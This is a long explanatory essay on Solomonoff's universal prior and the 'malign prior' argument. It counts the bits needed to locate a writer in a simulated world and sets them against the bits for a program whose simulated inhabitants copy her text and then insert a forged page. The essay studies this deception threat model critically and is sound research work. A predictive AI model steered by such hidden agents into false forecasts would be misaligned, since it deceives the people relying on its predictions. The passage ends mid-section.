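# How a universal prior locates the writer of a text, and whether strategic agents can exploit it

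## What a universal prior says about text

A universal prior is a probability distribution over strings of symbols. It gives every computer program a weight of about 2^-L, where L is the program's length in bits, and the probability of a string is the total weight of the programs that print it. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed it in 1964 as a general method for predicting how a sequence continues, and many writers call it the Solomonoff prior. The method assumes only that some computation could have produced the sequence.

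Philosophers have treated the universal prior as a candidate solution to the problem of induction, and computer scientists have used it as an ideal for judging practical predictors. A newer dispute arises because the prior includes programs that simulate whole worlds, and some of those worlds may have inhabitants who choose what the program prints. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and others have argued that such inhabitants could manipulate the prior's predictions for their own purposes.

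Whether they are right is largely a matter of counting bits, which is easier with an example. A writer has typed 300 pages of a book and is about to type page 301. At 2,000 characters a page and eight bits a character, the finished pages form a string x of 4.8 million zeros and ones. The task is to assign a probability to each possible next page.

### Programs, machines and description length

A program here is a finite string of bits that runs on a reference machine, also called a universal machine. This machine is a fixed, idealised computer that can simulate any other computer when given suitable instructions. One can think of it as a programming language. In the usual set-up, the machine reads its program from left to right and cannot erase what it has printed, so its output only grows.

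The description length of a thing, also called its Kolmogorov complexity or K, is the number of bits in the shortest program on that machine that specifies it. Neth (2022) illustrates this with toy Python programs in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. Two lines of code print zeros forever. Code that prints ten zeros and then ones forever also needs a counter and a test, so its description is longer. A string with no regularity has no description much shorter than itself, because the program has to contain the string. The writer's 300 pages fall somewhere in between. English is full of regularities, so their description length is well below 4.8 million bits.

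The universal prior M gives the string x this probability:

M(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p), over every program p whose output begins with x.

The sum includes only minimal programs, meaning those that no longer produce x if their last bit is removed. Otherwise, padding a program with unused bits could inflate the total. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives an equivalent description, in which the machine runs a random program with each bit chosen by a coin flip. The chance that the flips produce a particular program of L bits is 2^-L, so M(x) is the chance that the machine's output begins with x.

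Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the shortest program for x usually dominates the sum. But longer programs can also matter if there are enough of them. For example, 1,024 programs that are each ten bits longer than the shortest have the same total weight as the shortest.

### Prediction and fixed odds

The probability that y follows x is M(xy)/M(x). This is the share of the total weight of programs that print x that belongs to those that go on to print y.

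Suppose only two programs print the writer's 300 pages. Program A is a million bits long and continues with page y. Program B is three bits longer and continues with a different page, z. B has an eighth of A's weight, so page y gets probability 8/9 and page z gets 1/9. The million bits of length common to both programs cancel out, so only the three-bit difference affects the forecast.

Bits therefore measure odds on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of n bits means odds of 2^n to 1. Ten bits give 1,024 to 1, and twenty give about a million to 1. New text multiplies the odds between two programs by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, so the odds do not change if both predicted it equally well. Suppose program B is ten bits longer than program A and both reproduce everything the writer types. The odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of A after the first page, and they remain the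 same however many pages follow.

A third program, C, outputs probabilities instead of fixed symbols. (Rathmanner and Hutter explain that a prior over such probabilistic hypotheses agrees with M up to a constant factor.) If C is ten bits shorter than A but predicts worse by a hundredth of a bit per character, its initial advantage is gone after 1,000 characters, or half a page. By the end of page 300, it is 5,990 bits behind. A long text therefore counts heavily against a slightly worse predictor, but it doesn't change the odds between two equally good ones. If two programs make the same predictions for 300 pages and first differ on page 301, they reach that page with the odds they started with.

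### The bound on total error

The main mathematical result in the prior's favour is a bound on its log loss. A predictor's log loss on a symbol is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that symbol before seeing it. Suppose a computable process μ with description length K(μ) generates the text. The sum that defines M includes programs for μ, with a weight of about 2^-K(μ), so M(x) is at least roughly 2^-K(μ) times μ(x). Taking logarithms shows that M's total loss on any text exceeds μ's by at most about K(μ) bits. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) gives a two-line proof of the general result that, on every sequence, a weighted mixture of predictors loses at most -log w more than a member with weight w.

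The limit holds however long the text is. If the source is deterministic and has a description of 1,000 bits, M's total loss is at most 1,000 bits. Each symbol to which M gave a probability of one in a thousand adds about ten bits to the loss, so at most about a hundred such symbols can occur.

The bound does not determine when the errors occur. All hundred could fall on the first page or on page 301. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, note that the universality of M rules out useful statements about its accuracy at particular moments. They instead bound the error that remains after x. Up to a constant, it is at most the description length of the source given x, plus the description length of the number of symbols seen so far. This bound is often much tighter. In their example, a sequence repeats one random colour image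 of 512 by 512 pixels. The old bound allows some 6.3 million bits of error, while the new one allows only a constant amount after the first image.

The term for the number of symbols seen reflects the fact that a program can copy the true source up to position n and then depart from it. The extra bits it needs are roughly those that specify n and the departure. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that after n ones in a row, M gives a zero a probability of about 2^-K(n). A break in the pattern is therefore more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a million is easier to describe, though both probabilities are minute. In the writer's case, 300 pages of perfect prediction do not rule out a program that switches on page 301. Specifying the number 301 takes at most about 17 bits, plus a constant that depends on the machine.

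### How much depends on the machine

These lengths depend on the reference machine. Any universal machine can run programs written for any other once it has a translator, so switching machines changes description lengths by at most a constant, the length of the translator. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that the limit on the number of prediction errors also changes by at most a constant. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field regard the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

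But a constant can be very large. Leike and Hutter mention a machine whose shortest program has more than m bits, so its error guarantee is empty for the first m symbols. Neth imagines a "gruesome" machine for which ten zeros followed by ones is simpler than all zeros, so that after ten zeros its prior favours a one. Sterkenburg shows that the description lengths per symbol on two fixed machines converge as the text grows. He also shows that the two lengths can differ by any amount if the machines are picked after the text is fixed, as it is with the 300 pages.

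*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a practical solution in which everyone agrees on one obvious reference machine and people keep writing in their preferred languages through interpreters. The choice of machine then matters little. This settles disputes among those who accept the machine, but it gives an outsider no reason to accept it. Long-run convergence doesn't help much here either. Neth grants that priors based on different machines almost surely come to agree as data accumulate, but the data do not yet distinguish between programs that have matched every symbol so far.

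Between two programs, a ten-bit lead on one machine can become a deficit on another. The lead is sure to survive a change of machine only if it exceeds the combined length of two translators, one in each direction.

### Uncomputability, and what "universal" can mean

No algorithm computes M. Finding M(x) requires knowing which programs eventually print x, and there is no general test for whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will. One can run all programs in parallel and add 2^-length each time one of them prints x. The running total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far it still has to go. (Beings inside a simulated world face the same obstacle if they want to consult the prior, and *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* bases an objection on this.) Predictions are even harder to estimate because each is a ratio of two values of M. The estimated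 ratio can rise and fall as the two totals grow, so a later estimate is not necessarily better than an earlier one.

The philosopher Sterkenburg concludes from this that the prior is not universal in any strong sense. The argument goes back to Hilary Putnam, who proposed in 1963 that a universal method of prediction should eventually learn to predict every computable pattern and should itself be computable. No method meets both conditions. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence of two symbols by choosing, at each step, a symbol to which the predictor assigns no higher a probability than the other. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never does better than a coin flip on it.

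Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin tried to get around the obstacle by loosening the second condition to admit every distribution that an algorithm can approximate from below. This wider class contains a distribution, M, that dominates all the others. But the predictions derived from M fail the loosened condition, because they are ratios and cannot in general be approximated from below. Putnam's construction then works again in a modified form. Sterkenburg concludes that every method anyone can run has restrictive assumptions built in, and that it is better to examine those assumptions than to aim for a universal ideal.

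Rathmanner and Hutter, by contrast, call the prior "completely objective" and defend it as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. Neth replies that anyone who falls back on this defence gives up the other one, the appeal to long-run convergence, because different computable approximations may disagree for ever.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor whose average log loss, over texts drawn from the universal mixture, is within η bits of the ideal. The added error is only of order η when averaged over sources by their prior weight, but the worst case for a single source of description length K is of order η times 2^K. If η is a thousandth of a bit and K is only 30 bits, η times 2^K is already about a million bits. They prove that for infinitely many sources, some approximation is that bad. Their proof takes an opening passage with a tiny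 probability under the mixture and replaces the predictions after it with coin flips. This adds almost nothing to the average loss, but it adds a very large loss for a source that begins with the passage. Any 300 pages of a real book are such a passage, so the loss bound for M gives very little assurance about page 301 to someone who uses an approximation.

None of this refutes the argument about simulated inhabitants, which requires only a predictor that weighs programs by length. M need not be the one correct prior. Sterkenburg's criticism is a stronger objection to a later step, the inference from M to predictors that people actually build.

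### Two questions about page 301

One way to predict the writer is to simulate the world she lives in. The laws of physics may have a short description, but a program that runs them produces an entire universe, and the writer is only one person in it. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* makes the general point that a hypothesis about someone's observations has to describe both the universe and a place and time within it. The number of bits needed to locate the writer in the universe is the location cost.

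Someone other than the writer might also supply the next page. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* observes that very simple rules, such as those of Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours), can generate rich worlds, and argues that agents with preferences will probably arise in some of them. Suppose such agents arrange for their world's program to print the writer's 300 pages exactly, followed by a page 301 of their own choosing. If that program is ten bits shorter than the one that simulates the writer, their page 301 is about 1,000 times as likely as the writer's.

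## Counting the bits needed to reach the writer

A ten-bit difference in program length is enough to decide which page 301 is most probable under the universal prior, so the length of the program that simulates the writer matters. This program, called a direct world program, simulates our world, locates the writer's keyboard and outputs what she types. It must specify four things, which together determine its length: the laws of physics, the starting conditions, the writer's location, and a read-out rule that turns some feature of the simulated world into output symbols.

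### The four parts of the price

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked on these questions since the 1990s, writes the total as

K(physics) + K(starting conditions given physics) + K(pointer given the rest).

K(physics) is the length of the shortest program for the rules by which the world changes over time. The middle term counts the extra bits needed to describe the simulation's initial state. "Given physics" means that this description can use anything in the laws without restating it, such as the types of particle. The pointer includes both the bits that specify the location and the read-out rule. It can refer to anything the simulation has produced, such as the thousandth star to form.

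The count has no term for the writer's body, language or knowledge because these arise as the simulation runs, and the universal prior does not penalize running time. An earlier proposal by Dai counted bits the same way, using two terms. If n bits generate a universe and m more bits extract some pattern from it, that universe adds 2^-(n+m) to the pattern's weight.

*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) shows why the pointer's length must be counted. A few lines of code can write out the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on as one endless string, which contains every finite text, including the writer's 300 pages. But stating where the pages begin takes as many bits as describing them outright, so the short program saves nothing. A program that runs all other programs has a milder form of the same defect. It contains our world, but picking that world out takes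 as many bits as describing it.

A program can also have shorter laws but a longer pointer, or the reverse. In Hutter's example, Sun-centred astronomy has simpler laws than Earth-centred astronomy, but it needs an extra change of coordinates to give the sky as people on Earth see it. If both models predict equally well, the Sun-centred one is better only if its laws save more bits than the change of coordinates adds. The best direct world program has the fewest bits in total, so its laws need not be the shortest available.

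### Why the largest simulation can be the shortest program

Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, lists four programs that would predict a person at a keyboard:

- Simulate the person and their immediate surroundings.
- Simulate the whole Earth and read what that person types.
- Simulate the whole universe from its beginning and read what that person types.
- Simulate a different universe that has reason to simulate ours, and read what the person types in the inner simulation.

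The universal prior weights a program only by its length, regardless of how much computation it takes. A small simulation would save computation on a real computer, but it needs a long description of its starting state. The writer's brain has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons. At one bit per connection, a snapshot of her brain would be about 20 million times as long as her 4.8-million-bit text. A snapshot of the Earth would have to include billions of brains. The early universe, by contrast, seems to have been nearly uniform, so a short rule could describe it.

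Long running times can take few bits to specify for a similar reason. The number 10^60 has a very short description, while a patternless number near 10^20 takes about 67 bits. A program that runs for 10^60 steps can therefore be shorter than one that stops after a patternless number of steps near 10^20.

The small simulation's one advantage is that the writer is easy to find in it. Xu expects "pick out the typing" to be a very complicated procedure in a simulated universe, but still thinks simulating the universe may be the shortest option. The snapshot figures support this, since even a clumsy procedure for finding the writer would take thousands of bits, compared with trillions for a snapshot of her brain.

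The program with an outer universe is shorter only if describing that universe takes fewer bits than describing ours, and the difference exceeds the number of bits needed to locate our world inside it. If the outer universe's inhabitants alter what the inner simulation prints, the program becomes agent-controlled.

### Laws and starting conditions

Hutter estimates the length of a program for known physics by imagining someone writing it down. The standard model of particle physics and the theory of gravity take about a page, including their constants. Definitions of the symbols and the underlying mathematics take two more. Turning all this into working code might bring the total to ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits). He guesses the shortest program might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. A forum writer called interstice estimates that the laws take only a few hundred bits.

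Both figures are estimates. Hutter calls his a rule of thumb and warns that the axioms are probably inconsistent as they stand, and that it is unclear how to get from them to a simulation. The lower figure leaves very little room for equations once the constants are included. The standard model has about 20 constants that nobody can derive from anything simpler. By a standard rule that Hutter cites, a smooth statistical model fitted to n observations needs about ½ log2 n bits for each constant. With 4.8 million observations, that is about 11 bits each, or 220 bits in total. Anyone who estimates a few hundred bits for the whole program is therefore assuming that some deeper theory is much more compact. String theory has few free constants, but Hutter expects no saving from it, because the program would have to specify which of the theory's many possible worlds is ours.

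Neither estimate gives a separate figure for the starting conditions. If the early universe was as uniform as it appears, they add little.

Two programs that simulate the same physics use the same number of bits to specify its laws, so those bits cancel when we compare the programs. The fifty-fold disagreement matters only when we compare one of them with a program that uses different laws or none.

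### Place and time

The most straightforward pointer is a set of coordinates in space and time. The observable universe has a volume of about 3.6 × 10^80 cubic metres, so choosing one cubic metre takes 268 bits. It is about 4.4 × 10^17 seconds old, so choosing one second takes another 59. The total is roughly 330 bits, or 41 bytes. A finer grid needs surprisingly few extra bits. The last row of the table uses the Planck length and Planck time, the scales at which current theories of space and time stop being reliable.

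| Size of the target | Bits for place | Bits for time | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 cubic metre, 1 second | 268 | 59 | 327 |
| Cube 1 micrometre wide, 1 microsecond | 328 | 79 | 407 |
| Cube 1 Planck length wide, 1 Planck time | 615 | 203 | 818 |

These figures assume that the simulated universe is no larger than the part we can observe. If it is 1,000 times as wide, specifying the place takes 30 more bits. In an infinite universe, no pointer can use the same number of bits for every place, and places near the origin of the coordinates get the shortest descriptions.

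Hutter reaches a lower figure by using lists instead of coordinates, because a list of stars skips the empty space that coordinates have to cover. The Sun's place in a list of all the stars that have ever existed, sorted by age, takes about 75 bits. The Earth's place among eight planets takes 3 bits, and one person's place among seven billion takes 33, for a total of about 111 bits.

But a program can use such a list only if it can recognise stars, planets and people in a mass of simulated particles, which makes it hard to do much better than ordinary coordinates. The lists save 216 bits compared with coordinates for a cubic metre and a second, so the code defining all three must fit in less than 27 bytes for the lists to help. That is very little for a definition of a person. A mixed pointer could pick the Sun from the list of stars and then give coordinates within a cube 300 million kilometres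 wide. Specifying the place would then take about 190 bits instead of 268, but a ten-byte definition of a star would use up the saving.

### From a place to a text

To locate a text, the program has to do more than pick out a cubic metre of space. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so the writer almost immediately leaves any cubic metre that is fixed relative to the Sun. The pointer therefore has to follow an object, and the program needs a rule for what counts as the same object a moment later.

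According to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the laws of physics do not specify what any particular agent observes. Further "bridge rules" have to give the agent's location and translate basic physical quantities, such as the quantum wavefunction, into observations, such as the pixel values of a camera. Hutter also uses a video camera as his standard observer, with a separate program for its position, orientation and powers of perception.

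For a camera, the read-out rule has to find the sensor, put its pixels in order, convert electric charge into numbers and repeat this at the right intervals. For a text, the rule also has to encode human conventions. If it takes its data from the keyboard, it has to detect which switches close and match each key to a character. Specifying an arbitrary matching of 100 keys to 100 characters takes about 525 bits, more than specifying the coordinates of the room. The rule also has to handle the shift and delete keys, since the finished pages don't contain the sentences the writer removed.

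Reading the computer's memory avoids some of this, because the simulated computer has already turned the keystrokes into stored characters. The rule must still distinguish a one from a zero in a memory cell, put the cells in order and follow the file when the computer moves it. It may also have to convert the character encoding, because x uses eight bits per character and her software might use sixteen.

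The program must also start at the right keystroke, because an error of one would put every later character in the wrong place. If she makes ten million keystrokes in her life, specifying which one begins the book takes up to 24 bits. A rule such as "start when this file first appears" may be shorter if the program already has a way to recognise files.

Copies slightly reduce the number of bits needed. The same pages may exist in memory, on a disk and in a backup, and each copy gives another program that prints x. Eight such programs of equal length save three bits.

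Interstice estimates that the location, read-out rule and quantum branches together take more than 10,000 bits to specify. He gives no breakdown, but the coordinates can account for only about 800 bits, even on the finest grid, so the rest must come from the read-out rule and the branches. One kilobyte of code for the read-out rule would be about 8,000 bits.

Hal Finney, a cryptographer who developed Dai's idea, gave a much smaller estimate. He thought it would take about 300 bits to locate a brain and under 1,000 bits for the whole program that reads its state. Part of the gap arises because he leaves out quantum branches, and the rest because nobody has written such a program. The choice of reference machine adds uncertainty, since a 100-byte translator can shift any of these lengths by 800 bits.

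Hutter calls the number of bits needed to find an observer tiny, while interstice makes it the largest part of the total. They disagree less than it seems, because interstice's 10,000 bits include random noise and the observer's powers of perception, and Hutter's 111 bits leave out both.

### Quantum branches

Quantum theory gives probabilities for events, so the laws and the starting conditions do not determine what the writer types. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, and the pointer has to select the right branches. If only one outcome happens, the program has to assign it a probability. Either way, an outcome with probability p adds -log2 p bits.

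Hutter adds a third term, −log2 P(x), to the lengths of the world program and the observer program. P(x) is the probability that the two programs together assign to the observations x. He notes that quantum noise makes the third term huge for otherwise elegant theories.

Finney saw that having to specify a branch of the universe could ruin the approach. If the universe splits every nanosecond or faster, a pointer to one branch would be far longer than the text it locates. A program that simply contained the 4.8 million bits of text would then be shorter than any program that found the text by simulating the universe.

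The solution is to select a set of branches instead of one. The pointer doesn't need to specify whether an atom decays in a distant galaxy, because that makes no difference to the book. The number of bits needed to select the set depends only on the total probability of the branches in which the pages appear at the right place.

That share may still be very small. Each parent passes on one chromosome from each of 23 pairs, so a couple can have a child with any of 2^46 combinations. If quantum chance decides which combination occurs, specifying one conception takes 46 bits, and specifying 220 takes about 10,000. The writer has many more than 220 ancestors, but the program has to specify only the history that affects the text, and a woman with different great-grandparents might have typed the same first page.

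Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose view Hutter reports, argues that quantum randomness may come from a short program, much as a computer generates random-looking numbers. A simulation that included this program would need no extra bits to reproduce every outcome. No experiment has revealed such a program.

### Fixing the location or letting the text reveal it

A direct world program can leave the writer's location uncertain and narrow it down as the text arrives, instead of stating it. This makes the program 330 bits shorter but adds the same 330 bits to its prediction loss.

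Suppose there are 2^330 possible locations. One version of the program includes a 330-bit pointer to the writer and predicts her text from the first character. Another version omits the pointer and gives every location an equal chance, so its probability for the text is the average over all locations. If only the writer's location produces the 300 pages, this average is 2^-330 times the probability that the first version gives. But the second version is 330 bits shorter, so it starts with 2^330 times the weight, and the two factors cancel exactly.

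Most of the loss comes early. If nearly all locations produce random eight-bit characters, each character of English eliminates 255 of every 256 such locations. The first 42 characters, less than a line, supply 336 bits. Separating the writer from other people who write in English takes longer, because their next characters often agree with hers. When half the remaining weight is on locations that would have continued differently, the next character adds one more bit to the loss.

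The equality also follows from the coin-flip picture of the universal prior, in which the 330 flips after the physics section select a location. The probability of the text is the same whether we count those flips as part of the program or as chance, but a comparison between programs must use the same convention throughout. If we counted the 330-bit pointer to the location for one program but omitted it for another, the second would gain a spurious advantage of 2^330 to 1.

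The two conventions differ in when they count the 330 bits. The program with the pointer has lost them before the first character, and the other has lost them by page 301. Some uncertainty can remain if several locations have produced the same text so far. Suppose the writer keeps two copies of her manuscript and continues only one. The first 300 pages are the same in both, so the forecast for page 301 still depends on the lengths of the two pointers.

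### Programs without a world

A text-only program predicts the pages from their regularities, such as spelling, grammar and the writer's habits, without simulating a world. It therefore needs no bits to specify laws of physics, a universe's starting state or the writer's location. It also has no inhabitants who could choose page 301. But it may predict less accurately than a program that simulates a world.

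Suppose a direct world program takes 12,000 bits and a text-only program takes 5,000, so the text-only program starts 7,000 bits ahead. If it loses an extra hundredth of a bit per character, its lead shrinks by 20 bits per 2,000-character page and lasts 350 pages. If it loses an extra tenth of a bit per character, the lead lasts 35 pages. In general, the text-only program stays ahead as long as the bits it saves in length exceed its extra loss on the text so far.

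For very short texts, the text-only program is clearly shorter. To output a line of 40 characters, it needs 320 bits for the line and a few more to print it, which is about as many as a simulation needs for the coordinates of one cubic metre and one second alone. For long texts, the outcome depends on how much information a simulation can derive that a text-only program cannot. The melting point of gold, 1,064 degrees Celsius, follows from the laws of physics. A text-only program has to store or guess the number, which takes about 13 bits for four arbitrary digits. About 500 independent facts of this kind would cancel the text-only program's lead of 7,000 bits.

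In a deterministic world the simulation has a much larger advantage, because the correct program predicts every character with certainty. If the best text-only program loses one bit per character, it is 600,000 bits behind after 300 pages, and no plausible difference in program length would offset that. If quantum chance has shaped the writer's life and choices, both kinds of program must learn about these from the text, and the gap is smaller. Nobody knows how much of a book's unpredictability comes from quantum chance.

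In his discussion of a camera feed, Christiano expects the direct description to be much shorter than existing compression programs. That comparison is not decisive, because programmers write compression software to run quickly on real computers, while the shortest text-only program could take any amount of time to run.

### Worlds, locations and which observer one is

When a program consists of a world and a pointer, the universal prior ranks places within a world as well as worlds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined what this implies for anthropics, the study of how to reason about which observer one is. He pictures the pointer as a claw that reaches into the simulated world and pulls out someone's observations. The prior gives more weight to people whose observations take fewer bits to locate.

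Carlsmith imagines a million identical people in identical white rooms with numbered doors. If the claw picks people by room number in binary, room 1 takes one bit and room 1,000,000 takes 20. Someone who has not seen their door number should then think room 1 about 500,000 times as likely as room 1,000,000. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe, because the people are equally real and a door number seems irrelevant to which person one is. He would not expect to win bets made on this basis. Finney tentatively accepted similar results, including that a large or slow brain has more weight than a small or fast one because it is easier to find.

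Unequal weights are useful when the number of rooms is infinite. Giving every room the same positive probability would make the total exceed one. Weights that fall as pointers get longer avoid this problem.

Carlsmith also questions whether the shortest programs have separate sections for the world and the claw at all. A program might use the same bits for both, for example by treating the code for the laws of physics as a set of coordinates. Locating someone who lived at those coordinates would then take almost no extra bits. Dai's formula allows for this, because its last term is the length of the pointer given everything else. But because the laws and the location may share bits, one cannot safely estimate them separately and add the results.

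He also asks why the shortest claw should reach a person. Concepts such as "observer" are hard to express in the language of particles, and a report on a single quark would seem much simpler. The writer's case partly resolves this, because a program that reports on a quark will not print her 300 pages and is therefore ruled out. But this doesn't determine how long the surviving read-out rules are. Carlsmith thinks that guesses about the shortest one come close to making things up, and the range from Finney's 1,000 bits to interstice's 10,000 supports his view.

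In a comment on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Dai writes that this was his main approach to deciding which observer one is until he gave it up for updateless decision theory. An agent using that theory chooses a policy for all the situations it might be in, so it does not need to settle which situation is actual.

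## Counting the bits for a program whose inhabitants choose the text

A direct world program may need thousands of bits to find the writer, because nobody in its world arranged her text for an outside reader. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that another simulated world could supply the same text with fewer bits. Its inhabitants would realise that someone might be reading their world from outside and would put the text where a short read-out rule would pick it up. They could then choose what followed page 300.

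Christiano calls such inhabitants consequentialists, which here means agents that choose actions for their effects on things they care about. A prior is malign if agents inside its hypotheses can steer its predictions for their own ends.

### The steps and their prices

The argument has six steps:

1. A short program simulates a huge world with simple laws. Christiano expects a Turing machine with only two to four internal states to be enough.
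2. Life appears in that world and spreads until it controls most of what happens there. The program contains no description of life, which arises as the simulation runs.
3. A read-out rule turns some feature of the world into output, and the inhabitants can both guess the rule and control the feature. Christiano puts the world and the rule together at a handful of bits.
4. Some inhabitants want to affect other worlds and see the universal prior as a way to do it. If one civilisation in 1,000 acts on this wish, the price is 10 bits.
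5. They find out which text someone elsewhere is trying to predict, and they send it accurately. The program needs no bits for the text itself, only for the inhabitants' choice of this target over others.
6. When a wrong prediction would serve their purposes, they send one.

Christiano thinks it plausible that consequentialists hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's weight, excluding the weight on uninteresting strings. Those fractions correspond to a total penalty of 20 to 30 bits.

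The estimate depends on how one counts. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table. With one tape, two symbols and n states, the table has 2n entries with 4(n + 1) options each, so specifying one machine takes about 14 bits for two states and 35 for four. But the machine in this debate has several tapes, and if it reads three, each state needs eight entries. Four states then need 32 entries, which take 128 bits even at four bits each.

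Christiano gives no example of a machine of this size with life in it. Ours is the only inhabited world we know of, and Hutter guessed that its laws take 16,000 bits to describe. Simpler inhabited worlds may well exist. A large enough pattern in Conway's Game of Life can act as a general-purpose computer, but it is an open question whether intelligent life can also evolve unaided under such simple rules. Xu expects that it can, because evolution is a simple mathematical regularity that should appear under many different laws. Once agents exist, almost any goal gives them a reason to gain resources and spread.

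### Mikulik's premise

Vlad Mikulik reduced Christiano's essay to a premise and a conclusion. The premise is that for some strings, a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to predict the string is shorter than the string's "intended generator". By this he means the process we would naturally credit with the string, such as a direct world program. The conclusion is that programs containing reasoners supply most of the prior probability of those strings.

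The conclusion follows almost immediately, because the prior gives shorter programs more weight. But the premise can be true of a forged text without affecting the forecast for page 301. Suppose the direct world program takes 12,000 bits. A forged page in ordinary English might take 2,000 bits to encode, at one bit per character, so a program that copies the writer for 300 pages and then prints the forgery takes about 14,000. If an agent-controlled program produces the same forgery in 13,000 bits, it accounts for nearly all of the forgery's probability. The writer's real page is still 2^1,000 times as likely as the forgery, because the direct program is 1,000 bits shorter than the agent-controlled one.

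Mikulik's general argument for the premise supports only two claims: a string with a very long intended generator leaves room for a program that describes a reasoner and its goals, and there are so many possible programs that some reasoner probably favours such a string. To argue that the forgery can match the real page's bit count, Mikulik relies on Christiano's evolved civilisations. The program containing them has to specify only a world and an output location, which he expects to take about as many bits as the direct world program.

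In Christiano's version, the program specifies only the conditions under which its inhabitants exist. The inhabitants find the text by simulating other worlds, and the running time this takes does not lower the program's weight in the prior. One commenter objected that this cannot work, because a program that describes a deceiver must contain everything needed to describe the true text, plus the deceiver. The objection would hold if the program itself spelled out the text.

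### A universe in sixteen bytes

Xu puts a figure on the price by using the Game of Life as the simulated world.

| Part of the program | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| Rules of the game | 6 bytes | Shortest version by hobbyists who compete to write tiny programs |
| Starting pattern | 8 bytes | A guess that some pattern in an 8 by 8 square leads to intelligent life |
| Read-out rule | 2 bytes | Read one cell at long, regular intervals |

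The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range, which is 80 to 8,000 bits.

The rules take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu uses the lowest figure because the inhabitants can concentrate on people whose reference machine happens to allow a short program for the inhabitants' world. On a machine where the rules take 96 bytes, the total is 106 bytes, or 848 bits.

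The starting pattern is the weakest item. An 8 by 8 square has 2^64 possible patterns, and nobody has shown that any of them leads to life. Xu, who disclaims expertise, points out that ten live cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever and twelve are enough for one that copies itself in HighLife, a variant of the game. But a pattern that copies itself is far from one that evolves, and in an otherwise empty grid it would have to build everything around it. A program could instead fill the grid with the binary digits of pi. That would probably take tens of bytes, and the grid would very likely contain every small pattern somewhere. This option makes a total of a few hundred bits easier to believe than 128, though it doesn't show that life would follow.

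Two bytes can specify any one of 65,536 read-out rules. Xu assumes that the chosen cell is easy to specify, and lets the interval be whichever large number has the shortest description. The rule can be this short because the inhabitants can write the book in eight-bit characters before they send it. The program therefore doesn't need a table that matches keys to letters or instructions for following a computer around a room. It reads one bit at a time, and 4.8 million readings give the 300 pages.

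### A motive worth ten bits

Christiano's 10 bits for the inhabitants' motive are converted from a probability. If one in 1,000 otherwise similar civilisations tries to control the prior, the programs in which this happens have a thousandth of the weight. He bases a figure like this on our own civilisation. We cannot predict what it will do over billions of years, but it seems overconfident to give less than one chance in 1,000 to its doing something it has a plausible motive to do. Lowering the estimate to one in a million would add only 10 more bits.

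Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher who wrote a reply to Christiano, accepts the conversion but warns that 10 bits is not negligible, because a difference of that size can decide the comparison.

Civilisations can also randomise. If they pursue the project with a probability of 1% and otherwise ignore it, the resources they expect to use fall a hundredfold, while their programs lose only 7 bits of weight. Cohen replies that randomising reduces the expected benefit as well, just as someone who thinks $100 is too much for a pair of shoes gains nothing by buying them with a probability of 1%.

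Christiano answers that influence is not proportional to weight. If the inhabitants' programs have 1,000 times the weight of the writer's, they control 99.9% of the forecast, and halving their weight leaves them with 99.8%. The loss is this small only while their lead is large. Giving up 7 bits of a 10-bit lead cuts their odds from about 1,000 to 1 to 8 to 1, or 89% of the forecast. If they start with the same weight as the writer's program, giving up 7 bits leaves them with less than 1%.

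The project needs a great deal of computing, which the inhabitants might prefer to use for things they value directly. Xu thinks the project could still be worthwhile, because much of the computing would only have to be done once for many target worlds. Texts that depend on the exact course of history are harder to reproduce. To reproduce 300 pages by one particular writer, the inhabitants may have to simulate her world in fine detail. If quantum chance shaped the book, even a perfect simulation gives many possible books, and the inhabitants have to choose among them. They lose the same −log2 p bits as the direct world program. Defenders of the argument concede that this difficulty might leave the prior benign on real data.

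Rival civilisations could also want opposite things. Xu suggests that if 100 worlds have equal weight and different aims, each could act with 1% probability and take the whole prize when it does. Each would expect the same share as in a contest, but without the conflict. This assumes that civilisations that never meet can follow a common policy.

The inhabitants' motive depends mainly on somebody using the prior. Mikulik doubts that anyone would act on the universal prior in its true form, and if the inhabitants doubt it too, they have no reason to devote resources to manipulating it. Xu describes a possible equilibrium in which everyone distrusts the prior, so nobody uses it and nobody tries to corrupt it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist reaches a similar result by arguing that if the manipulators are themselves trying to work out which program they live in, they are potential victims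 too, and similar reasoners might all refrain from manipulation.

Christiano accepts part of this. In his account nobody has to run the programs, since people can reason about what they would print. Whether this gives an agent in a program a reason to act depends on its decision theory, and he writes that the whole argument fails if no agents reason in the required way. He adds that someone who uses the prior might avoid this problem by simulating the early history of several civilisations to see which ones commit to manipulation, because a simulated civilisation would have an ordinary causal reason to commit. But this again assumes a user who has enormous computing power and pays attention to such civilisations.

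### Three hundred honest pages and a false one

A program that predicts 300 pages correctly and then outputs a forged page seems to need extra code for the switch. A direct world program modified to do this does need the extra code, because it has to contain both the page number and the forged page.

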